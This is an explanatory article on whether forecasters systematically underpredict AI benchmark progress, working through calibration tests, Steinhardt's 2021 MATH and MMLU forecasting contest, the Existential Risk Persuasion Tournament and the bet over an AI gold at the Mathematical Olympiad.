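# Is AI benchmark progress systematically underpredicted, or are the misses selectively remembered?

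## What does it mean to say that AI benchmark progress is underpredicted?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The tasks may be math problems, programming jobs or exam questions. Most people follow the state-of-the-art score, which is the best score any system has reached by a given date. Since at least 2019, funders and research groups have asked people to forecast these scores months or years ahead, and enough of the target dates have passed to compare the forecasts with the results.

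A common view is that forecasters underestimate AI progress. Vox's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025), about the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament that began in 2022, has a headline ending in "They were all wrong." *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) argues that AI improved faster over the previous eighteen months than almost everyone expected. Todd finds the largest errors among the general public and superforecasters, who are generalists who forecast accurately in earlier, mostly geopolitical, tournaments. AI experts also underestimated progress, but by less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd says he underestimated it too. On a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025, he estimated that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematical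 problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September of that year.

### Three claims that share a name

To be wrong is one thing and to be too low is another, and talk of underprediction often runs together three claims that need different evidence:

1. Median forecasts of benchmark scores are too low on average.
2. Forecasters give ranges that are too narrow, so large surprises are common in both directions.
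3. Errors lean low across forecasters, benchmarks and years.

Forecasters can be overconfident, giving ranges that are too narrow, without expecting too little progress. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, found a clear case of this overconfidence before any results were in. He had asked his readers for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, each as a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was what share of the other contestants the best off-the-shelf system would beat in a well-known programming competition. The readers' ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no possible result could fall inside more than half of them. If their 90% confidence had been justified, about nine in ten ranges would have contained the result. Carlini saw the same overconfidence in readers who thought that AI would soon put everyone out of work and in readers who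 thought it was a fad.

The claim about medians does concern direction, but one or two large misses can make it true. Suppose nine forecasts are exactly right and the tenth is 62 points too low, as Todd's FrontierMath estimate was by September 2026. The average error is 6.2 points on the low side, although the forecaster has no general habit of guessing low. The claim about errors across forecasters, benchmarks and years is that such a habit, usually called systematic bias, exists. This claim matters to a reader of the next forecast because only a habit gives grounds for adjusting that forecast upwards.

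### How a forecast is made, settled and scored

A useful forecast begins with a question whose answer will be hard to dispute. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* gives an example from a survey, which asked what the best normalised score on the original seven tasks of RE-Bench would be by 31 December 2025. RE-Bench is a set of open-ended machine-learning problems from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The wording fixes the tasks, the measure and the date. After that date, whoever runs the survey settles the question by a stated rule and source, which forecasters call resolution.

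Some forecasters give a single number, while others give a probability distribution, which also shows how unsure they are. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance that the best score on a hypothetical benchmark will be below 40, a 25% chance that it will be below 48, 50% for below 55, 75% for below 63 and 90% for below 72. The median is 55, so the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to be above or below that score. The 80% range runs from 40 to 72, leaving 10% of the probability at each end. If the best system then scores 63, the outcome percentile is 75, because the forecaster put 75% of the probability below that score. A percentile near 100 means the result was far higher than the forecaster expected, and a percentile near 0 means it was far lower.

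"Median forecast" can also mean the middle answer in a group of forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares these medians with the year's results. For FrontierMath, the median was 40% and the result was 40.7%. For Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, the median was 20 points too low. The medians alone don't show how bad a 20-point miss is, because the same gap could put the result at the 60th percentile of an uncertain forecast or the 99th percentile of a confident one.

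Evaluators use scoring rules to rank forecasters by accuracy. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) calls a rule proper if the ideal forecaster, whose stated distribution is the one that generates the outcomes, gets the best expected score. Under a strictly proper rule, forecasters therefore have no reason to report anything other than what they believe. One such rule, the log score, depends only on how much probability density the forecaster placed on the value that occurred, and it penalizes overconfidence severely. It doesn't show whether a forecast was too low or too high. Two symmetrical forecasts of the same shape, one centred 20 points below the outcome and the other 20 points above, get the same log score. So a bad score on AI questions is not evidence of underprediction until someone has checked the direction of the errors.

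### The outcome-percentile test

Forecasts are calibrated when events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field's theory and practice, defines a forecast as calibrated if the outcome is indistinguishable from a random draw from the forecast distribution.

F(x) is the probability that a forecaster gives to a result of x or lower. The outcome percentile is 100 × F(result). It is 30 or less exactly when the result is at or below the forecaster's 30% point, which happens 30% of the time for a calibrated forecaster. The same holds for every other number between 0 and 100. So in the long run, a forecaster with no bias and ranges of the right width will have percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100, with a tenth between 0 and 10, another tenth between 10 and 20, and so on.

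Departures from an even spread have recognisable shapes. In a histogram of the percentiles, Bosse and colleagues explain, bias usually produces a slope, ranges that are too narrow produce a U, and ranges that are too wide produce a hump in the middle. Here are three invented forecasters, each with ten settled questions:

| Forecaster | Outcome percentiles, sorted | Average | Above 50 | Results inside the 80% range |
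|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 4, 17, 23, 38, 46, 55, 61, 72, 88, 93 | 49.7 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Leaning low | 31, 48, 58, 67, 74, 82, 89, 93, 96, 99 | 73.7 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Ranges too narrow | 1, 3, 6, 22, 44, 57, 71, 94, 97, 99 | 49.4 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The calibrated forecaster has one percentile in each tenth of the scale. Ten independent draws would spread this evenly only about once in 2,800 tries, so real records from good forecasters look less even. For the same reason, *Forecasting* advises choosing the number of bars carefully when a histogram has few cases.

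For the forecaster who leans low, seven of the ten results fall inside the 80% range, close to the expected eight, so checking only the ranges would miss the bias. The bias shows in the percentiles: eight are above 50, three are above 90 and none is below 30. An unbiased forecaster with ten independent questions would see eight or more results above the median about once in 18 tries, so that count is weak evidence. The average percentile, 73.7, is better evidence because it also reflects how far above the median the results were. The same unbiased forecaster would reach an average at least that high about once in 250 tries.

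The forecaster with narrow ranges was surprised most often. Six of the ten results fell outside the 80% range, three on each side, but on average the results were almost exactly in the middle. The ranges were too narrow, which is Carlini's complaint, but the forecaster did not systematically underpredict progress.

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, applied this test to real AI forecasts. The funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned the questions in 2019 from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. Prieto first reversed the measures on which a lower number is better, so that a high percentile always meant fast progress. The pooled forecasts were less accurate than usual for the site, with an average log score of 0.701 against 2.17 for all its resolved questions of the same numerical type (on Metaculus's scale, higher is better), but he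 found no sign of bias in the set as a whole. When he separated the questions by subject, the forecasts of benchmark scores turned out too low and the forecasts of computing power and numbers of research papers too high, so the overall result depended on the mix of questions.

### The rival explanation

Suppose an author writes about the forecaster with narrow ranges and mentions only the results at the 94th, 97th and 99th percentiles. Readers will see three striking underpredictions by someone who has no overall tendency to underpredict. The rival explanation of the popular claim is that something like this has happened on a large scale, because forecasters err in both directions but people repeat the forecasts that were too low.

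Some evidence suggests that predictions about AI err in both directions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at surveys that asked researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, when AI would reach particular milestones, such as translating as well as a fluent amateur. Of the milestones that the article could judge, the researchers had placed six too early and six too late. *2025 in AI predictions* collects public statements, and the errors in those about 2025 lean towards expecting too much. It also records bolder predictions about 2026, such as Vector Taelin's "AGI is coming in 2026, more likely than not" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people across most kinds of work). These two sources give little reason to think that everyone underestimates AI, but they don't refute the popular claim about benchmarks.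 Milestones in a survey are not benchmark scores, and people who announce predictions in public may well be bolder than people who fill in a questionnaire. *2025 in AI predictions* also notes that selection is a problem for its collection.

Checking every forecast, not just the often-cited ones, can help distinguish the two explanations. If forecasters systematically underpredict progress, outcomes will cluster at the high percentiles of their forecasts across all questions. If people selectively repeat the underpredictions, outcomes will cluster there in the cited cases but be spread evenly across percentiles in the full set. Both explanations could be true, with selective repetition making a moderate bias look larger.

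### What a fair test needs

The forecasts have to be on record before the outcome, because people who know a result tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was. This hindsight bias distorts memories of what anyone expected. Vague statements are hard to score even when they are dated. Todd reviews figures he published in March 2025 and judges about three on track and three or four too slow, but he grants that they were not formal forecasts. They have no ranges, so we can't calculate outcome percentiles for them.

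Every question in the set has to be counted, each at the date its forecast was for. Because a state-of-the-art score cannot fall, a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low in September but cannot prove too high until the end of December. A tally made before then can include forecasts that were too low, but none that were too high. Todd wrote in October 2026, and several of his comparisons are with forecasts for the end of that year. The FrontierMath miss is real whatever happens by December, but a tally made in October is biased towards forecasts that were too low. A benchmark on which AI systems still do badly is evidence of overprediction only if someone had forecast a higher score by that date.

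Finally, there have to be enough questions, and they have to be independent of one another. This is the hardest condition to meet. One new training method can raise scores on mathematics, programming and science benchmarks in the same year, and a forecaster who did not foresee it will be too low on all of them for that single reason. If every pair among ten outcome percentiles has a correlation of r, their average is only as informative as the average of 10 / (1 + 9r) independent ones, which is fewer than two when r is 0.5. The average of 73.7 in the table would be a one-in-250 event if the questions were independent, but with that correlation it is about one standard deviation above 50, which is not unusual. Bosse and colleagues advise against formal tests of calibration in most applied work because forecasts are so often correlated. Prieto used such a test, so his finding of no overall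 bias deserves some caution.

By this standard, much of the best-known evidence is thin. Todd made five formal forecasts. Three outcomes fell within his ranges, and his two misses, on FrontierMath and on a programming benchmark, were both too low. A forecaster with no bias would have two independent misses both come out too low a quarter of the time, and these two were hardly independent. The Vox headline is based on a tournament with 172 questions. Only 38 had known outcomes when the organisers reviewed it in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, and the finding about AI benchmarks rests on four of those. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models under human direction, lists the shortage of resolved forecasts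 among the field's main weaknesses. Forecasts by different people, about different kinds of task and from different years would do much more to make up for this shortage than further questions about the same benchmarks in the same year, which would add little.

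## How wrong were the first commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores, made in 2021?

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a contest to forecast progress on four AI benchmarks. Entrants had until the end of September to predict the best score any system would reach on each benchmark by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Open Philanthropy, which also funded the questions that Prieto analysed, paid for the contest.

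The forecasters entered through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts, and gave a probability distribution for each question. The prizes were small. Each benchmark had $5,000 spread over the four dates, which Steinhardt calculated was about $80 per person with 60 to 70 participants. The whole contest, which also covered two topics in computing power, had $30,000 in prizes, of which only $3,000 was for 2022. If the organisers split that $3,000 evenly among the topics, the average entrant could expect $7 or $8 for forecasting one benchmark's score in June 2022.

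Two of the benchmarks test language models. MATH consists of high-school mathematics competition problems, and the system has to produce the answer itself. The best score when the contest opened was 6.9%. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from high school to professional level, and the best score was just under 50%. The other two test computer vision. In Something Something v2, a system identifies what a person is doing with an object in a short video clip. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, is the share of images that a system still labels correctly after someone has altered them slightly to fool it.

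Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, quotes the rules for the two language benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. A score counted if a paper or an official announcement from a company's laboratory reported it by the date being forecast, even if the system was not public. Developers could train a system for MATH in any way that did not use the test problems, but a system trained specifically on MMLU data did not count for MMLU. Steinhardt decided unclear cases on MATH.

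For MATH, the forecasters expected 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt thought this pace was surprisingly fast, because he had expected the problems to stay hard for years. He wrote at the time that he was curious how the forecasters were reasoning.

### The results of June 2022

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Result minus forecast | Place in the forecast distribution |
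|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | Above the 90% range |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | Above the 90% range |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Inside, on the high side |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Inside, on the low side |

The forecasts were 11.6 points too low on average, mostly because of MATH. For the other three benchmarks, they were 3 points too low on average.

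Two of the four results fell outside the 90% ranges. If the questions had been independent, a calibrated forecaster would have had at least two such misses about once in 19 tries. They were not, because the records on both MATH and MMLU came from large language models that Google and its sister laboratory DeepMind released within about three months of each other.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was the only score to fall short of its forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI systems' capabilities were improving quickly while their safety properties improved slowly. The evidence for that contrast is slight, since the shortfall was about a tenth the size of the MATH miss and the result was inside the forecasters' 90% range.

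### Was the MATH miss an accident of timing?

The 50.3% came from Minerva, a language model whose results Google released on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. The day before, the best score on MATH was 6.9%, the same as when the contest opened. If Google had waited another day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been 5.8 points too high. Scores on two benchmarks would then have been above their forecasts and scores on the other two below, and the average error across the four would have been less than one point.

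So the June 2022 question alone is weak evidence that the forecasters expected too little progress. Their forecasts for later dates are much better evidence, because a day's delay would not have affected them. They had expected 21% by June 2023, and the result was 69.6%, more than double even their 31% forecast for June 2024. For June 2025 they had expected 52%, in effect placing Minerva's score about three years too late. Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a separate question on Metaculus, resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. If the same scores were eligible for both questions, the 2025 forecast was at least 42.8 points too low.

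These extra dates strengthen the evidence that the MATH forecasts were too low, but they still amount to one miss. With them, the direction of error is known for seven of the forecasts made in 2021. Six were too low, four of them about MATH. Once Minerva had scored 50.3%, the MATH forecasts for 2023 and 2024 were bound to be too low, because a record score cannot fall.

Google built Minerva by further training an existing language model, PaLM, on technical writing that kept its mathematical notation, which earlier collections of web text had often filtered out. Minerva wrote out its reasoning before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. It also attempted each problem many times and gave its most common answer as the final one, which works because mistakes can lead to many different answers, while correct attempts usually agree. According to Steinhardt, this voting added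 almost 17 points. Without it, Minerva would have scored about 33%, still 20 points above the forecast.

### Were the forecasters at fault, or the contest?

Hypermind's interface limited how wide a forecaster's distribution could be, so forecasters who wanted to put some probability on very high scores could not always do so. Some results may therefore have fallen outside ranges that would otherwise have contained them.

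Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, complained about the limit on forecast width before any results were in. He had also been more sceptical than the crowd about progress on both MATH and MMLU. Afterwards, he estimated a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% range if he had been free to choose the width, and he thought the same might be true of the crowd. His MATH forecast had not used even the maximum width. With a more flexible interface, he would probably have given high scores more weight, but he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. The limit could plausibly explain the MMLU miss, but it is unlikely to explain the MATH miss.

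One forecast Steinhardt commissioned avoided most of the contest's weaknesses. He paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026. Their tool, unlike the contest's, let them draw a distribution of any shape. Minerva's score of 50.3% in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. The score of 94.8% on Barnett's question puts the eventual outcome even further into the forecast's top quarter.

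This makes it unlikely that low pay and a clumsy interface were the main reasons for the miss on MATH. Lifland is a member of Samotsvety, though, so the check isn't fully independent, and both forecasts may share some reasoning.

Lifland (2022), in *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*, gives two reasons for his errors on both benchmarks. He had underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had drawn them to the field. He had also paid too little attention to how fast scores had risen on other new language benchmarks, such as SuperGLUE, where systems had overtaken humans in about a year and a half. Lifland credits the second point to the AI researcher Owain Evans, who gave the example of LAMBADA, a benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Evans argued that forecasters should spread their probability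 widely when few systems have attempted a benchmark, and that they should have given even a score of 80% on MATH more than a 5% chance. He admitted that he was arguing this in hindsight, but the LAMBADA scores were available in 2021, so a forecaster could have used them.

Lifland finished 70th of the 146 forecasters ranked for 2022, slightly above the middle, even though he had missed badly on two benchmarks, so most of the field evidently made similar errors. When a reader suggested that all the forecasts were proving too low and that human-level AI would therefore come sooner than expected, Lifland replied that a few data points should not change anyone's view too much. An earlier analysis of Metaculus' AI forecasts had found weak evidence that they overestimated progress. But he thought MATH and MMLU were more relevant than the average question in that analysis.

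### The forecasts made in 2022 for June 2023

After the first results, Steinhardt urged machine-learning researchers to put their own forecasts on record. He published his on 17 July 2022, after he and his research group had spent an hour on them.

For MATH, the group first listed ways to improve on Minerva. For example, a better method than majority voting for choosing among the model's answers might add 8 points, and conceivably 25. If a large organisation made a serious attempt, Steinhardt expected a gain of about 21 points, which would take the record to 71%. He then looked at the trend, putting the rise from 6.9% to 50.3% at about 2.9 points a month. At that pace, the record would reach 85% by June 2023. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a large initial jump, so he assumed 60% of that pace and again got 71%. He also allowed a 12% chance of no significant progress.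 After seeing the Metaculus median of 74%, he raised his own from 71% to 73%.

Steinhardt started his MMLU forecast with the two best existing models. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, but Minerva was much better on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up a third of the benchmark. A model with the strengths of both would score about 74.2%, and Steinhardt thought it 65% likely that someone would build one within the year. After accounting for further improvements and the past trend, his median forecast was 82%.

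Metaculus had opened its own question, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), on 4 July. The rules for a companion question, *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, stated that it should resolve identically to Hypermind's. Three sets of forecasts made in the summer of 2022 can therefore be compared:

| Median forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, mid-July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
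| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus | 74% | 83% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The source for the Metaculus median on MMLU is a reader's comment under *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. The figure is consistent with Steinhardt's remark that his own forecast was close to Metaculus's.

In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. He had expected slightly too much progress on MATH and too little on MMLU. He judged that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had, because its forecasts were a little higher and his larger error was on MMLU. He had adjusted his MATH forecast towards the Metaculus median, so the two forecasts were not independent successes.

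Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH, where the result fell inside a fairly narrow distribution. On MMLU, the result was far outside their distribution for the second year running. They had less excuse this time, because Steinhardt had published his reasoning four weeks before their forecasts closed on 14 August, and had pointed out that their median was lower than the score he could get by combining two existing models. One participant wondered whether the pooled forecast still included entries from 2021 that nobody had updated, which would explain part of the gap. The participant also suspected that Hypermind's habit of plotting the current score next to the question had drawn less informed forecasters towards low numbers.

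The 2023 MATH result also depended on a detail of the rules. It came from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a paper by OpenAI researchers who had trained GPT-4 further on mathematics. They also had a better way of choosing among the model's answers, which added about 10 points, but Steinhardt disqualified that version because its training had used data that the rules excluded. Its score of nearly 80% would have made all three medians too low. With the eligible result, the Metaculus crowd overpredicted, and by more as the date approached. Its last median was 76.3%, and the result on Metaculus, 69.6%, was below even the crowd's lower quartile of 70.7%. On MMLU, the crowd's last median was 86.6%, very close to the result Metaculus recorded, but OpenAI had published GPT-4's score in March 2023, so the forecasters had probably seen it by then.

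Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He attributed the gain on MATH mainly to training the model on its own step-by-step solutions (8 points) and to GPT-4's larger size (5 points). Most of the sources of progress he identified had been on his original list. He had forgotten that larger models would also be trained on more data, and that a new model might be worse than Minerva in some respects. GPT-4, for example, had less specialised mathematical training. This review is some evidence of skill. The percentiles alone provide hardly any, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have two independent results both fall between the 25th and 75th percentiles only a quarter of the time, and many biased forecasters would occasionally do the same.

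The second year's results make it harder to attribute the first year's misses to a fixed habit of underprediction. In 2021, Steinhardt underestimated MATH scores even more than Hypermind's crowd did, but a year later he slightly overestimated them. He had treated his past underestimates as a reason to raise his forecast. Hypermind's crowd had seen the same results and still set its MMLU forecast far too low. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also forecast both benchmarks in 2022, but for 2024 and 2030, so their forecasts could not be scored against the 2023 results.

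### The later dates

In July 2022, Metaculus users also forecast scores for the contest's last two dates, June 2024 and June 2025. Steinhardt recorded their medians as 83% and 88% on MATH, and 88% and 93% on MMLU. If the 94.8% on Barnett's question is eligible here too, the crowd's MATH forecast for June 2025 was at least 6.8 points too low. Its MATH forecast for 2023, made the same month, was too high.

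The Metaculus question on the MATH score for June 2025 closed to forecasts on 29 June and was due to resolve two months later, but in mid-October the site still listed it as awaiting resolution. The crowd's median was by then 97.2%, close enough to the maximum that the exact result hardly matters for judging the 2021 forecast of 52%.

Whether a system may use a calculator or run its own code matters more, because many competition problems become easy when a program can try a thousand possible answers. Soon after the 2023 date, researchers reported 84.3% on MATH with a version of GPT-4 that could run code. A commenter who had helped collect the benchmark's human scores said such results did not count, and pointed to a clarification posted under Barnett's question in early 2022. Another commenter found nothing in the text of the later Metaculus question that excluded them. Barnett's result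 can still be used as a minimum for June 2025, since a score that qualifies without tools would also qualify where tools are allowed.

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, so the best score on both later dates was at least that high. But the Metaculus medians for those dates were 88% and 93%, so we can't tell from this minimum whether the forecasts were too high or too low. Because Steinhardt's 2023 review covers only MATH and MMLU, his contrast between fast progress in capabilities and slow progress in robustness is based on a single date, June 2022, when robust accuracy was 3.8 points below its forecast.

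## How far did superforecasters and experts underestimate AI in later surveys?

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people answered questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and the climate. The AI questions included what the best scores on MATH and MMLU would be in 2024. Participants typically submitted a first forecast in about July and a final one in October. Minerva had scored 50.3% on MATH by then, so they could see how badly Hypermind's forecasters had done the year before.

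Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams to discuss their forecasts and write up the best arguments for higher and lower ones. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy because they wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views about threats to humanity.

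The organisers have published conflicting counts of the participants. One Forecasting Research Institute post lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while another, which Bridget Williams wrote with the institute, lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The second must be right, because 89 superforecasters completed the survey at the start of the tournament.

The superforecasters earned that label in a 2015 study or did very well in later tournaments run by Good Judgment, a forecasting company. The organisers found the experts by advertising and approaching university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. Only some of the 80 experts worked on AI. Williams and the institute warn that their biology experts were not representative of the field, since people who work on catastrophic risks probably worry about them more than their colleagues do.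 The AI experts may have been unrepresentative in the same way, and may also have expected faster progress than a typical AI researcher.

### The four AI results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by the middle of that year. Of the four questions behind its finding that both groups underestimated AI progress, three were about benchmark scores: MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which consists of multiple-choice questions about long passages of text. The fourth was the year in which an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for high-school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had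 assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The first three rows probably show the probability that forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the one achieved. They cannot show the probability of the exact score, because a forecaster who spreads probability over a wide range gives almost none to any single value. On that reading, subtracting the probability from 100 gives the outcome's percentile. The MATH result, for example, was at about the 91st percentile for superforecasters and the 79th for experts.

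Giving a low probability to something that later happened does not prove the forecast was mistaken, and some of these probabilities weren't low. The experts gave the QuALITY result slightly less than an even chance, so it is hard to call that forecast a miss.

The three benchmark questions had a fixed date and would have resolved whether progress was fast or slow, but the Olympiad question could resolve by mid-2025 only if an AI system had already won gold. Otherwise it would have stayed open, and nobody could yet have scored the forecasts, whether they were too early or too late. It is therefore safer to judge the groups on the three benchmarks first.

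On those three, the average outcome percentile was 88 for superforecasters and 70 for experts. If the questions were independent, an unbiased forecaster would average 88 or higher about once in 120 tries and 70 or higher about once in eight. But large language models set all three records, so the questions were not independent. If each pair of percentiles had a correlation of 0.5, the superforecasters' average would be about 1.6 standard deviations above 50 and the experts' less than one. This is moderate evidence that superforecasters expected too little progress on these benchmarks, but the experts' results are compatible with no bias.

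Steinhardt had correctly expected the experts to do better than the superforecasters. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, he compared the tournament's forecasts for 2024 with what the Metaculus crowd expected in August 2023, when it had an extra year of information. The crowd gave a 25% chance that the MATH result would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 50% chance that the MMLU result would. For the experts' 95th percentile, the chances were 15% and 30%. If the institute calculated its probabilities on the same basis, neither result exceeded the superforecasters' 95th percentile, since they had given each more than a 5% chance.

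Steinhardt also found that the superforecasters had started much lower. In their first forecasts, the 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, less than five points above the score Minerva had just achieved. The record passed 55% within a year. He attributed the low forecasts to the superforecasters' failure to predict Minerva's result. He thought some may have run out of time, but still considered their intuitions miscalibrated. He added that the experts may have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva in time.

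Later in the tournament, at least some participants knew about the earlier misses and tried to learn from them. One cited the results of Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress!" The superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts, but not enough. The experts' final median was 80%, almost the same as the 80.7% Steinhardt forecast for 2024. His 95th percentile was 97.5%, against 95% for the experts, and he attributed the difference to having practised calibration more.

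The 38 resolved questions also covered other indicators of AI progress, but the institute's summary gives separate results only for these four, and benchmark scores may not be typical of the rest. According to a post by the Forecasting Research Institute, the tournament also included a question on how much developers would spend on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. In the earlier questions that Prieto analysed, forecasts of benchmark scores and computing power erred in opposite directions.

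### Who expected gold at the Mathematical Olympiad?

Math Olympiad contestants have six problems to solve over two days, with four and a half hours each day. In July 2025, OpenAI and then Google DeepMind announced that their models had solved five of the six, enough for an unofficial gold medal, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*.

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers known for their work on the risks of advanced AI, had forecast this before the tournament's participants did. In November 2021, they looked for a prediction on which their views of AI progress clearly disagreed. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance of an AI winning gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 at 8%, and the chance of one solving the hardest problem at 4%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16% for gold. Christiano treated this as 16% because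 Yudkowsky didn't give a higher number when invited to.

Both men therefore thought gold was unlikely, so the result could only show whose forecast was less wrong. Christiano proposed measuring this in bits, where one bit means that an observer who had trusted the two equally should now trust one twice as much as the other. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one bit, because he had given that outcome twice Christiano's probability. If none did, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because their probabilities for that outcome were close, at 92% for Christiano and 84% for Yudkowsky. A reader objected that one bit was far too much credit for forecasts neither man had thought much about, and Christiano largely agreed. By the same measure, the tournament's experts earned 1.9 bits against its superforecasters on this question.

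Forecasts of the same event varied enormously:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Probability of gold by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% |
| Christiano | 2021–22 | 8% |
| Tournament domain experts | 2022 | 8.6% |
| Yudkowsky | 2021–22 | At least 16% |
| Manifold traders | Soon after the market opened | 40–58% |
| Manifold traders | 2025, before the result | 45% |

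Manifold is a website where people trade on predictions with play money. A reader of Christiano's post opened the market on whether an AI would win gold at the International Math Olympiad, and another reported pushing its price down from 58% to 40%, a bet that seemed "a steal on the merits". The early price is weak evidence of what traders believed because, as the second reader complained, the bet would tie up money for years, which discourages people from correcting a price they think is wrong. The later price is more informative. According to Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, traders at one point in 2025 thought gold slightly less likely than not, even though Google DeepMind had announced a silver-level result the year before. After OpenAI's announcement, the price jumped to 93%. Christiano later confirmed that an AI had succeeded, and the market resolved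 to yes.

At least one person bet money on faster AI progress. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a wager its author made with Michael Vassar after the release of GPT-4. So some people did expect a gold medal by 2026, but we can't infer from one bet how common that view was, because someone willing to stake $500 on an outcome is likely to be unusually confident of it.

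Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained why he thought his forecast had been too low. He had first thought that gold by 2025 was completely out of reach, but he raised his forecast within the same week after looking up past problems and the scores needed for a medal. AI hadn't improved in that week, so he concluded that his first error was about the Olympiad, not AI. He had been a contestant himself, and he called the error a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. He suspected that the same tendency, together with a wish to be consistent, had kept his final forecast too low. But he thought the larger reason for his surprise was that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

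The systems that reached gold in 2025 were language models, but Christiano had thought the most likely winner was a traditional automated theorem prover in a year when the medal threshold was low. Such a program might solve the geometry problems and some of the algebra by brute calculation. A reader who had served on the jury of a similar contest agreed that this made gold much easier than solving the hardest problem, and pointed to the 2015 Olympiad, where a specialised program might solve several of the five easiest problems. Christiano thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems, because they tend to need a new idea each time.

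All this is good evidence that the Olympiad result surprised well-informed people. But it is one event, however many people forecast it, and it came from the same advances in mathematical reasoning that raised scores on MATH.

### The same forecasters expected too much of climate technology

If superforecasters and experts habitually underestimated new technology, their forecasts about clean energy should have been too low as well. They were far too high. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, both groups overestimated how quickly two climate technologies would improve by 2024:

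| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The forecasts for carbon capture were 32 and 60 times the actual result, much larger relative errors than any on the AI benchmarks. So forecasters did not underestimate AI because they doubted technology in general.

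In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The AI experts may have understood their subject better. It may also be that people who work on a technology tend to expect more of it, and that optimistic forecasts happened to be more accurate for AI in these years. Six questions are too few to tell which explanation is right, but the second is a reason not to assume that AI experts will always be more accurate.

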